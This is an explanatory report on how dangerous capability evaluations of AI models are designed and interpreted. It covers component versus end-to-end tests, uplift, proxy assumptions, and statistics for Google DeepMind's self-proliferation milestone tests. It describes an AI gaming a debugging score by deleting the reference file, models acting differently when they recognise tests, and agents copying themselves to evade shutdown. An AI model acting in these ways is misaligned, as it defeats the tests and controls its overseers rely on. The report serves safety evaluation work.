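# End-to-end tests and component tests in AI threat assessment: when to use which

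## What the two kinds of test measure and what each can prove

Developers of large AI models use dangerous capability evaluations to test the models for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Several developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards, and they use these evaluations to find out whether a new model has reached one. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although it is often hard to judge whether a given test measures what it should.

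A component test examines one capability, or one step of a harmful undertaking, in isolation. In an end-to-end test, a model, or a person using it, must carry out all or most of a simulated version of the undertaking, from start to finish. The two kinds of test can give different results for the same model. A model may do well on every component test and still not complete the undertaking. It may also fail a test of one step but reach the goal in a way the evaluator did not think of.

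### Terms, with a harmless example

Suppose that someone who has never made sweets wants a friend in another town to receive a box of glossy filled chocolates. There are four steps:

1. Choose a recipe and work out the quantities.
2. Buy the ingredients and tools.
3. Temper the chocolate, which means melting and cooling it at controlled temperatures so that it sets hard and shiny.
4. Fill, pack and post the chocolates so that they arrive whole.

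If the outcome were a harm, this would be a threat pathway, the sequence of steps by which a given actor with a model's help, or a model in the actor's place, would cause a given harm. How much the model adds depends on the actor. A pastry chef can already temper chocolate, so a model adds little for her. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 piece from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares an actor's resources to a ladder. States, criminal organisations and laboratories start with different rungs in place, and the evaluator should measure how far the model moves each of them up.

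An evaluator could run a component test of step 3 by giving beginners a bowl of chocolate and the model's instructions, then counting how many temper it properly. An end-to-end test would give them a kitchen, a budget and a deadline, and count the boxes that arrive in good condition. The end-to-end test also covers the work between the steps, such as noticing that a filling is too wet or deciding whether to start again when the money is running out. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the same point about hacking, noting that multi-step scenarios bring out skills such as chaining actions together and making decisions with partial information.

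Tempering is the bottleneck here. A bottleneck is a step that is required to complete the pathway and that currently stops most actors. Shopping is required, but it stops almost nobody. Gilding the chocolates would stop most beginners, but it isn't required, because the friend would get her box without it.

Evaluators can't release a pathogen or attack a power grid to see whether a model helps, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe or legal tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) requires that performance on the proxy correlate with the capability of concern. In its worked example, capture-the-flag tasks (self-contained hacking exercises solved by retrieving a hidden string) stand in for finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. End-to-end tests need proxies too, such as a harmless organism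 for a laboratory trial, or a simulated computer network (a cyber range) for a multi-step attack.

Uplift is the increase in an actor's success that access to the model causes, compared with the same actor without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without the model keep their search engines and other ordinary tools. If 5 of 100 beginners deliver an intact box unaided and 15 of 100 do so with a model, U is 3. If nobody succeeds unaided and someone succeeds with the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. They also want a third group of runs in which the model works alone, to separate real collaboration from a person passing on the model's finished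 answer. The ratio needs the raw rates beside it: U is 5 when success rises from 1 to 5 per cent and only 2 when it rises from 40 to 80 per cent, an increase that brings ten times as many additional successes.

"Uplift" has different meanings in different evaluation reports, so readers should check which one a report uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND researchers use the word for any gain in human performance, that the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and that OpenAI, which rarely uses it, means changes between model versions.

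The last term is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat actor. For an actor with basic skills, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests prompts that get around the model's refusals. For an expert, it suggests further training of the model and a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in stages.

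### Four results and what follows from them

Ruling out a threat means showing that a model cannot enable it, while ruling it in means showing that the model can enable it in the tested scenario.

| Result | What an evaluator may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | Rules out the pathway, but only if the step is necessary and the test is valid | Whether another route avoids the step; whether better elicitation would change the result |
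| Component success | This step no longer holds the actor back | Whether the actor can do the other steps and join them together |
| End-to-end failure | This actor did not complete this simulated pathway under these conditions | Which step failed; whether the set-up was at fault |
| End-to-end success | Rules in the threat for the tested scenario | Other actors and targets; real obstacles that the simulation left out |

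The first row shows why component tests are attractive. If beginners with the model's instructions cannot temper chocolate, and there is no other way to get a glossy shell, one cheap test rules out the whole pathway, and the evaluator can ignore the recipe, the shopping and the post. Success at individual steps does not similarly prove that beginners can complete the whole pathway. Whether anyone can estimate success at the whole from success at the steps is a separate problem, which Google DeepMind took on in its tests of whether a model could spread copies of itself.

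End-to-end failures are harder to interpret. If no box arrives, the model may have given bad advice about tempering, but the thermometer may also have been broken or the participants may have lost interest. Evaluators recover some of the lost detail with milestones, which are defined intermediate states that earn partial credit or let a test start partway through. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that under pass/fail scoring, a model that gets 90 per cent of a procedure right but fails at the last step scores zero, and it recommends building checkpoints into the test.

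If a small human trial finds no significant difference between the two groups, there may still be one. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example U = 5. Anyone who claims "no uplift" should then have to show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand. A low score on any kind of test can also have several explanations, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical evaluations. The model may be incapable, the elicitation may have been weak, or the testers may have left the safeguards on and not tried hard to break them. Under the standard, developers should state which results, if any, would rule a capability in or out.

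A successful end-to-end test requires the least inference, but it supports only a narrow claim. A trial with one model version and one group of participants is evidence about that configuration, a point *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes about human trials in general. Similarly, a beginner who can post chocolates in October may fail in July, when the heat can melt them.

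### The assumption behind component tests

Treating a model's failure on a component test as evidence of safety assumes that any model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes this assumption part of the standard structure of an "inability argument", which holds that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause the harm. A red team, whose members play the attackers, first lists the strategies someone could use to cause unacceptable outcomes. It then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies.

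Let D mean that the model can do the dangerous task and P that it can do the proxy. Failure at the proxy (not P) implies that the model can't do the dangerous task (not D) only if D → P. Success at the proxy doesn't show that the model can do the dangerous task, because that would require P → D, which is a different and much stronger claim.

Goemans and colleagues list several ways the inference can fail. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. Skills can interact, so separate scores may understate what a model can do when it combines them. Testers may also stop improving their prompts and tools too early. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model useless for a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one, so they propose testing the pathways that demand the least sophisticated capabilities. They also recommend conservative thresholds to allow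 for elicitation techniques that outsiders discover later.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a more basic objection. D → P holds only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task, and a single unanticipated route around the proxy makes that false. In the chocolate example, one such route is compound coating, a substitute made with vegetable fat that sets glossy without tempering. A test of step 3 would clear a model that failed it but told the beginner to buy compound coating instead.

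Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption that causing harm requires competence at the proxy may be defensible for human misuse, roughly because evaluators with enough domain knowledge can hope to know the routes that malicious people know. This gets harder when the malicious people work for a state. For AI systems that act on their own, they see no clear way to justify the assumption, because such a system may exploit routes that no human would take and that need no competence at the proxy. Elicitation is also harder to defend for these systems. Testers assessing misuse only have to get more out of the model than misusers could, for instance by working with a version that lacks safety training, while testers assessing autonomy have to get close to the limit of what the model can do.

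Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model could fail a proxy and then manage the real task, but they give no measured case of this. Some evidence suggests that test designers do miss possible routes. Gekker and colleagues retell the case of an AI system whose debugging task awarded points for output identical to a certain file. The system deleted the file, output nothing and got a nearly perfect score. That was a false pass, whereas the objection concerns false failures, but in both cases the designer missed a possible route.

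End-to-end tests depend less on this assumption. If the evaluator counts only the boxes that arrive, the beginner with compound coating counts as a success, regardless of what anyone believed about tempering. Some of the problem remains, because a simulation contains only the routes its designers built or left open. Models are also increasingly able to recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), which can invalidate the results of either kind of test.

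### The Frontier Model Forum's three types of assessment

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers combine these tests. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose member companies include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report mainly describes what those members do, so it is evidence of industry practice but not independent evidence that the practice is adequate.

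A relative capability assessment takes days and uses mostly automated benchmarks to compare a new model with one that evaluators have already examined. The developer can clear the new model by showing either that it is weaker than a model already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as a model that safeguards made safe, provided the new model will get similar safeguards. The test does not include any threat pathway. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that benchmarks often bear only indirectly on real risks and that developers seldom validate them well. Developers also run the same benchmark in different ways, and a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once the best ones score near the maximum.

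A bottleneck assessment is close to what this report calls a component test. Domain experts name the steps that hold attackers back, and evaluators test whether the model removes those obstacles. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. If novices with the model still perform well below experts on the key technical tasks, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck remains. The Forum worries most that the experts may have named the wrong step. A model that is poor at devising new biological threats could still help a weapons project in ways that nobody tested. A model that fails a test with today's tools could also pass it with next year's. Evaluators usually test one model at a time, so they can miss the risk from an attacker who combines two models with complementary strengths.

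Threat simulation assessments correspond to end-to-end tests, although the Forum asks only for "substantial segments" of a scenario. They do not require assumptions about which capabilities are bottlenecks. They can also quantify the risk and show whether proposed safeguards would be enough. However, they can understate the risk, since a negative result may come from a small sample or a slightly wrong scenario. They can also overstate it, because the organisers of a trial supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which removes obstacles that a real attacker would face. Legal and safety limits force testers to use proxies here too. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and doubts that running one for every model is feasible or even informative. It suggests periodic studies of the risk from AI models in general, with results that developers could then apply to representative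 models.

The suggested order runs from the least to the most resource-intensive assessment. Developers start with a relative assessment, test bottlenecks if that cannot rule out concern about the model, and simulate the threat if no identifiable bottleneck remains. The Forum adds that developers may run the types in parallel or repeatedly, and that there "isn't always a precise line" between bottleneck and threat simulation assessments. For example, a laboratory trial of several connected steps could reasonably be called either.

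This order has a weakness that follows from Barnett and Thiergart's objection. If the experts' list of bottlenecks is wrong, the model passes at the second stage and never reaches the simulation that might have exposed the mistake. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may run human uplift studies at any stage to check their assumptions about bottlenecks, which could catch such an error.

### The decision that the test serves

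Gekker and colleagues at the evaluation company Pattern Labs tell evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform before they design it. They derive the threat scenarios, the critical capabilities and the danger threshold from that decision, in that order.

Clearing a model for release requires ruling out threats, and the serious mistake is missing a real danger. A model's clear failure at a well-understood bottleneck can be enough to rule out misuse by people, and the test can be finished in time for a release schedule. For autonomous systems, the same failure is much weaker evidence, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart give.

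Triggering safeguards takes less proof. A developer whose model has overcome the known bottlenecks can add precautionary safeguards without running the simulation. If the safeguards prove unnecessary, they restrict a useful model for no benefit and, as Gekker and colleagues warn, reduce trust in the evaluation when a real risk appears. A developer who thinks the safeguards are excessive has a reason to pay for an end-to-end test, which could show that the model is ineffective in realistic conditions despite doing well on narrow tasks.

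Tracking risk over time calls for tests that evaluators can repeat on every model. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large human trials can take months while models change from week to week. They propose fitting a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores,

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where each BM is a benchmark score and each β is the weight that earlier trials give it. New trials would then serve as spot checks, or follow when the predicted uplift crosses a set limit. The method assumes that the link between benchmarks and uplift stays stable from one generation of models to the next, and a model with a new kind of skill could break that link.

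Researchers disagree about what human trials should deliver because they have different decisions in mind. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. It argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go choice and learn more from a rich description of how AI changes people's work. Vaccaro and colleagues want high statistical power because they expect trials to guide deployment. They have the better case for release decisions, which companies do base partly on evaluation results. The descriptive approach is more useful for understanding why a group failed.

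The choice of test also depends on the actor. For a model acting alone, Gekker and colleagues consider a single score for the completed task appropriate, because an unaided model that only partly succeeds does not bring about the harm. For a person using a model, they prefer separate scores for the sub-tasks, since help with any one of them may be what that person lacked. A skilled attacker may only want help with one gap in an otherwise complete plan. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests testing that gap directly instead of the full task. For such an attacker, a component test may be more realistic than an end-to-end test.

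## Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests: estimating a whole task from its steps

Self-proliferation is the ability of an AI agent to copy itself without human help. An agent here is a model with a scaffold that lets it run commands and browse the web. *Gemma 2*, a Google technical report, describes self-proliferation as starting goal-directed agents on other machines and acquiring the computing power and other resources that keep them running. In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which included self-proliferation tasks. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one of the models they tested, completed none of them from start to finish. Such a result is hard to use because a short string of failures could come from a model that would succeed once in thirty attempts or once in a million, and a developer would treat those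 two models very differently.

Phuong and colleagues therefore also tested the steps of each task separately and used the results to calculate a success rate for the whole task. The calculation is simple, but it depends on assumptions about how the steps fit together, and two later papers have shown how much the result changes when those assumptions fail.

### Three ways to run one task

The UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public re-implementation of the tests, covers ten tasks. In "Bitcoin wallet" the agent sets up a cryptocurrency wallet, and in "Install model" it gets an open-source language model running on a cloud server. Others include "Email setup", "Track employee" and "Celebrity endorsement". Each task covers only one part of what self-proliferation would require, so even a full run of one task, which Phuong and colleagues call an end-to-end run, is a component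 test of the larger threat.

In a full run, the agent starts the task from the beginning, and its success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of runs. For milestone runs, the tester splits the task into ordered milestones and starts the agent with the earlier ones already complete, so that it only has to reach the next one. Phuong and colleagues built these starting states from human-written solutions, according to *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024).

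The expert-guided run is for milestones where the agent failed all ten unguided attempts. At every turn the model produces 16 possible next actions, and software ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. The further down the expert goes, the more help the agent receives. The UK AI Security Institute describes the resulting score as a way to distinguish agents that are close to having a capability from those that are far from it.

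All of this takes staff time. In the re-implementation, a person must approve every action by default, because the agent has open access to the web and could send spam or delete files.

For example, the "Implement paper" task has four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From those forty failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated that each model's probability of success in one complete trial was below 1 in 2,700.

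The results for these models are out of date, but the method of inference is still relevant. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) stated that agents built on the models were not close to succeeding on most self-proliferation tasks. By July 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) listed four risk areas in its safety tests: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and deceptive alignment. Self-proliferation was not among them, although other evaluators went on to build their own replication tests.

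A later use of the same ten tasks shows how far step results and whole results can diverge. *Gemma 2* gives scores for three models, over 45 milestones in total:

| Model | Tasks completed in a full run | Tasks with every milestone passed separately | Milestones passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 |

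Gemini 1.5 Pro passed more than half of the milestones, including every milestone in two of the tasks, but it never completed a task. These results can both be true because a model that passes each of three milestones 30 per cent of the time will finish the whole task in fewer than 3 runs out of 100.

Google's *Model Page* (2024) gives the self-proliferation result for Gemma 2 27B as 1 of 10 challenges. That matches the number of tasks on which the model passed every milestone separately, but a reader could easily take it for the number of tasks completed, so it helps to check which count a summary table reports.

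### The product rule

Suppose a task has k milestones, and an agent can finish only by passing all of them in order. Let M₁ mean that the agent passes milestone 1, and so on. The chance of passing the first two is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second among runs that passed the first. Repeating this step for each further milestone gives

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁, M₂) × … × P(Mₖ | M₁, …, Mₖ₋₁).

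The vertical bar means "given that". The equation is an identity, so it holds even if the steps aren't independent, but each factor must be the success rate among runs that actually reached that step. A milestone run instead measures the success rate from a state that someone prepared, so using it in the equation assumes that the two rates are equal.

When every step has the same rate, the product falls quickly as the task gets longer:

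| Success rate at each step | 4 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | about 1 in 4 billion |
| 80% | 41% | 0.08% |
| 95% | 81% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 72% |

An agent that looks competent at every step can therefore be unreliable over a long task. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the same pattern in the probabilities a model assigns to actions. Further training produced successful long runs. The original model assigned the individual actions in those runs about the same probability as the actions it took itself, but it was extremely unlikely to produce the whole sequence.

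The last two rows of the table matter most for safety testing. Raising the success rate at each step from 95 to 99 per cent increases the 32-step rate from 19 to 72 per cent, but testers can't reliably detect that difference with ten runs per step, because a 95 per cent agent has a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten and a 99 per cent agent has a 90 per cent chance. Højmark and colleagues suggest that multiplying success rates across steps explains why some capabilities seem to appear suddenly, because a slightly lower error rate can turn a task that an agent nearly always fails into one that it often completes.

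The product rule works well when a task has one known correct path. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used it to forecast cost and reliability before paying for a million-step run. Every agent in that system followed the same strategy, so the researchers knew the correct input and output of each step in advance. They could test a random sample of steps, each as if every earlier step had gone right, and estimate the success rate for the whole task. Setting up a business or breaking into a network has no single correct path known in advance.

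### What separate step rates leave open

Suppose an evaluator knows only that an agent passes each of four necessary steps 80 per cent of the time when tested separately. Multiplying the four rates gives 41 per cent, but the true rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

To see why, imagine 100 complete runs, each attempting all four steps, and mark the 20 in which step 1 would fail, the 20 in which step 2 would fail, and so on. If the marks all fall on different runs, they spoil 80 runs and only 20 succeed. If they all fall on the same 20 runs, the other 80 succeed. In general, for step rates p₁ to pₖ,

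max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₖ)]) ≤ P(task) ≤ the smallest of the pᵢ.

Failures at different steps fall on the same runs when they have a common cause. A model might refuse a task outright in most conversations and do every step well in the few where it agrees. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract two-step example. A hidden coin flip at the start of each run decides whether both steps succeed, with probability r, or both fail. Someone who tests each step in separate, fresh runs sees a success rate of r for each and multiplies them to estimate r² for the whole task, but the agent completes it with probability r.

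The gap between the product and the true rate becomes very large when successes are rare. If four steps each succeed 10 per cent of the time, the product is 1 in 10,000, but a common cause could make the true rate as high as 1 in 10. The error is largest in the cases that matter most, because evaluators who want to rule out a threat usually deal with step rates this low or lower.

The identity still holds in this case. The hidden coin must have come up "succeed" in every run where the agent itself passed step 1, so the conditional rate for step 2 is 100 per cent and the product is correct. A human-written starting state loses that information, because the coin didn't affect the person who completed the earlier steps. Højmark and colleagues restarted their agents from the agents' own successful transcripts, which preserves at least the common causes that show up in the transcript.

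### Retries and saved progress

So far each run has had one try at each step. Real actors try again, and how much that helps depends on how much work they lose when a step fails. A beginner who makes dull, streaky chocolate can melt it and temper it again without going back to the shop. If the post crushes the finished box, she has to start over.

If a task has four steps and an actor has a 50 per cent chance of passing each one, a single run succeeds 6.25 per cent of the time. If the actor gets three tries at every step and keeps completed steps, the chance of failing a step all three times is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. The actor then passes each step with probability 87.5 per cent and the whole task with probability 0.875⁴, or 59 per cent. If any failure instead sends the actor back to the beginning, and the actor gets three attempts at the whole task, the chance that at least one succeeds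 is 1 − (1 − 0.0625)³, or 18 per cent. Both schemes allow at most twelve tries at individual steps, but saving progress makes success more than three times as likely.

Both figures assume that tries are independent. If an agent fails because it lacks some knowledge, it may fail the same way three times, and the retries add nothing. An agent that learns from its mistakes will do better than calculated.

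Saving progress also requires being able to tell whether a step has succeeded. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) distinguishes two practices that people often group together as "more attempts". One is to draw several complete runs and count a success if any of them gives the right answer. The other is to pass an intermediate result forward, which is reliable only for tasks whose intermediate states can be checked and then accepted or rejected. For example, a chocolate shell that has gone wrong looks dull, but an error in the second step of a long calculation may stay hidden until the end, in which case the actor has saved a wrong result.

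Many steps in self-proliferation have lasting results. For example, an agent that has registered an email account will normally still have it after failing to install a model. The success rate from single full runs would therefore understate what an agent that keeps trying could do, even if the test measured that rate perfectly.

### How many runs a rare success takes

The simple alternative to all this multiplication is to run the whole task many times. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that n failures leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

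p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent fails a task ten times out of ten, the upper limit on its success rate is 26 per cent, so an evaluator can't exclude a rate of one in four. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 runs, all of them failures, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes nearly 3,000. If each run occupies a cloud server and a human supervisor for hours, few organisations will do that many for every model.

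Testing milestones separately gives a more precise estimate for the same effort. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so that the whole task succeeds 1 time in 400. Of 100 full runs, about 95 will fail at step 1 and give no information about step 2, and most likely none will succeed. Testing each step 100 times from its own starting point gives about five successes at each, enough for a rough estimate of both rates. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate for the whole task, and its variance (a measure of how much the estimate would scatter across repeated tests) is nearly ten times smaller than that of the full-run estimate. Højmark and colleagues argue that dividing a task this way will almost always reduce the variance, as long as the milestones are compulsory.

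When every milestone run fails, multiplying the observed success rates gives zero, which is implausible. Phuong and colleagues instead used a Bayesian calculation. They started by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely at each milestone, independently of the others, and then updated that assumption with the data. After ten failures at a milestone, the mean of the updated distribution is 1 in 12. Four such means multiply to about 1 in 21,000, but the distribution of the product has a long upper tail. They reported its 97.5th percentile, which is just under 1 in 2,700 for "Implement paper".

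It would take nearly 10,000 full runs, all of them failures, to support a limit that low at 97.5 per cent confidence. Phuong and colleagues reached it with forty short runs per model by assuming that the four rates multiply, so the limit is only as trustworthy as that assumption.

### A comparison with full runs

Højmark and colleagues, a group of independent researchers and staff of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tested the assumption on tasks that agents complete often enough that full runs give a usable answer. They wrote or adapted ten harmless tasks with two to eight milestones each, several of them from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. The agents had to run code, use a command line and solve logic or arithmetic problems. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o for six tasks and the older GPT-3.5-turbo for four. They ran each task 100 times in full and each milestone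 another 100 times. They chose tasks in which each step depended on the result of the previous one, which should favour the milestone method.

The researchers then graded the full runs under two rules. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value at every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. Under the outcome rule, only the final answer counted.

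| Task | Milestones | Estimate from milestones (97.5% upper limit) | Full runs, strict rule | Full runs, outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 5 | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 2 | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% |
| Find who gave no Secret Santa gift | 3 | 32% (40%) | 38% | 48% |
| Use a Fibonacci number in two further sums | 3 | 25% (33%) | 27% | 29% |
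| Modify a program, run it, modify it again | 2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |

Under the strict rule, the milestone estimates agreed well with the full runs. The agents' success rate in the full runs fell outside the estimate's interval for only one of the ten tasks, the program-modifying one. Under the outcome rule, it fell outside the interval for seven of the ten, each time above the upper limit.

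The two rules differ on runs that reach the right answer without passing every checkpoint in order. An agent may skip a step, do the steps in a different order, or recover from a wrong intermediate value, but the milestone method's product counts only solutions that follow the prescribed sequence. Højmark and colleagues expect this undercounting to get worse in realistic work. Someone debugging a large program can often fix several faults in any order, and a milestone list that imposes one order leaves out most of the valid solutions.

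These measurements support Barnett and Thiergart's objection to proxy tasks. Unexpected routes led to underestimates in seven out of ten cases, on small and tidy tasks. Such errors are dangerous when a developer is trying to show that a model is safe, because the true rate exceeds the upper limit that the developer would treat as a safe ceiling.

The experiment provides less evidence about rare successes, which the method was designed for. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 20 per cent or more. The exception is the program-modifying task, where the milestone limit was 0.3 per cent. If that were the true rate, one strict success in 100 runs would happen about a quarter of the time. The three successes under the outcome rule are harder to explain by chance, since they would happen well under 1 per cent of the time at that rate. A single task is weak evidence, but its result is consistent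 with the others.

### Why the expert-guided estimates did worse

The expert-guided method turns the amount of human help into a probability. If the expert picks the i-th action on the list, the method treats that step as if the agent alone would have got it right with probability

1 / (i × (i + 1)).

The top action gets a value of 1/2, the next 1/6 and the one after 1/12, and choosing a lower-ranked action counts as more help. The values over all positions add up to 1, as probabilities should. The method then multiplies together the values for all the actions in the run.

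The ceiling of 1/2 makes the method underestimate success on tasks with easy steps. Even when nearly anything the model proposes would work and the expert picks the top action, the step halves the estimate for the whole task. Højmark and colleagues included a deliberately trivial task in which the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and repeats. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it in 96 per cent of full runs, but the expert-guided estimate was 0.4 per cent, almost exactly the result of eight halvings.

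All ten estimates were below the rates from outcome-graded full runs, most of them far below, and correlated little with those rates. Three guided runs per task is a small sample, but a larger one wouldn't have helped. The researchers had already left failed guided runs out of the averages, which raises the estimates.

Changing the formula wouldn't fix this either, for a reason given in the same paper. Information theorists measure help in bits, and each choice of the top action counts as one bit. If trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, are added to the end of an easy task with a low bit count, the success rate barely changes, but the count rises by at least one bit per step. With enough added steps, it equals the count for some very hard task. The two tasks have the same bit count but very different success rates, so no formula can convert the count into a rate.

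The score may still be useful for the more modest purpose of tracking progress, since a falling count on a fixed set of tasks suggests that models are getting closer to solving them. *Gemma 2* gives the expert help required to solve all ten self-proliferation tasks as 13,026 bits for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 12,462 for Gemma 2 27B and 11,046 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The three models rank in the same order by milestones passed. But if the score is read as a probability, even the best model's average of about 1,100 bits per task implies a success rate with more than 300 zeros after the decimal point.

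### What a record of failures can certify

When an agent fails every milestone run, evaluators usually want to know the risk over many attempts, because an agent in use may try thousands of times. In a preprint dated October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts the agent could make, given that record, before the risk of at least one complete success exceeds a chosen limit. The answer depends overwhelmingly on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails.

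The calculation reuses the "Implement paper" record, which has ten failures at each of four milestones. It sets the limit at a 1 per cent chance of completing the task, with 97.5 per cent confidence. A "try" here is one attempt at one milestone, and a complete run can use up to four tries.

If every milestone had the same success rate p, the chance of forty failures would be (1 − p)⁴⁰. This stays above 2.5 per cent as long as p is below 8.8 per cent, so the forty failures can't rule out success rates up to that level. At 8.8 per cent per milestone, the probability of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600.

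If any failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs those four successes in an unbroken row. Within B tries there are B − 3 places where such a row could begin, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) × 0.088⁴.

This stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 tries. Failed tries use up some of the possible starting places. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for this and also covers unequal rates extends the limit to 185 tries. The record covers 166 complete runs.

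If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes, which need not be consecutive. At the same 8.8 per cent rate, the chance of this is about 0.8 per cent after ten tries, the number confirmed in the record, and 1.2 per cent after eleven. At that rate, an agent that kept its progress would be almost certain to finish within 185 tries.

More testing helps much less when progress is safe. For the same four milestones, risk limit and confidence, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate:

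| Failed runs at each milestone | Tries covered if failure erases progress | Tries covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

(The middle column uses the simpler formula throughout, which gives 169 rather than 185.) When successes are rare, doubling the number of tries roughly doubles the risk if failure erases all progress. If progress is kept and there are four milestones, doubling the tries multiplies the risk by about sixteen, because the tries can combine in many more ways.

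Most real tasks lie between these extremes, with checkpoints that save progress at some milestones and not at others. The preprint also works out how to divide a testing budget in that case. With repeated tries, the agent will almost surely get through some stretches between checkpoints but will still rarely complete others. When the risk is small, an efficient evaluator should spread the tests evenly over the milestones in the hard stretches and run almost none on the others.

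For self-proliferation, the row of ten tries is probably closer to reality than the 185, since accounts, wallets and installed software usually remain in place when a later step fails. This is a judgement about the threat that milestone testing can't supply.

The preprint states that the certificates also rest on three assumptions the milestone runs don't test. It presents the reanalysis as a conditional calculation and makes no claim about the Gemini models.

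The task must have no alternative route to the goal and no milestone that can be skipped. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that even sequential tasks often don't meet this condition.

The calculation also assumes that the success rates stay under their limits whatever has happened earlier in the campaign, which rules out a common cause and an agent that improves with practice. In the hidden coin example, where one cause decides every step of a run, forty failures from fresh starts are compatible with an 8.8 per cent chance of completing the whole task. With that assumption, the figure was 1 in 16,600, about 1,500 times lower.

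Finally, the prepared starting states must be at least as easy for the agent to continue from as the ones it would reach by itself. A tidy human-written solution may well be easier to continue from than the agent's own messy work, in which case the test overstates the risk, which is the safer error. But the solution may also be laid out in a way that is unfamiliar to the agent. The agent would then have found its own work easier to continue, and the test understates the risk.

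More milestone runs from the same prepared states would not test any of the three assumptions. Full runs scored on the final result directly reveal alternative routes and common causes, but only if the agent succeeds often enough to produce some successes in the runs. A hundred failed full runs show only that the success rate is no higher than 3 per cent. This is a much weaker claim than 1 in 2,700, but it holds whatever route the agent takes.

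## Autonomous replication: a battery of component tasks and a simplified whole

Autonomous replication, which Google DeepMind tested under the name self-proliferation, means that an AI agent acquires resources, copies itself to other machines and keeps running there without permission. Shutting down one machine would not stop such an agent. *RepliBench*, the AI Security Institute's April 2025 announcement of a set of tests for this threat, says the harm could range from a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

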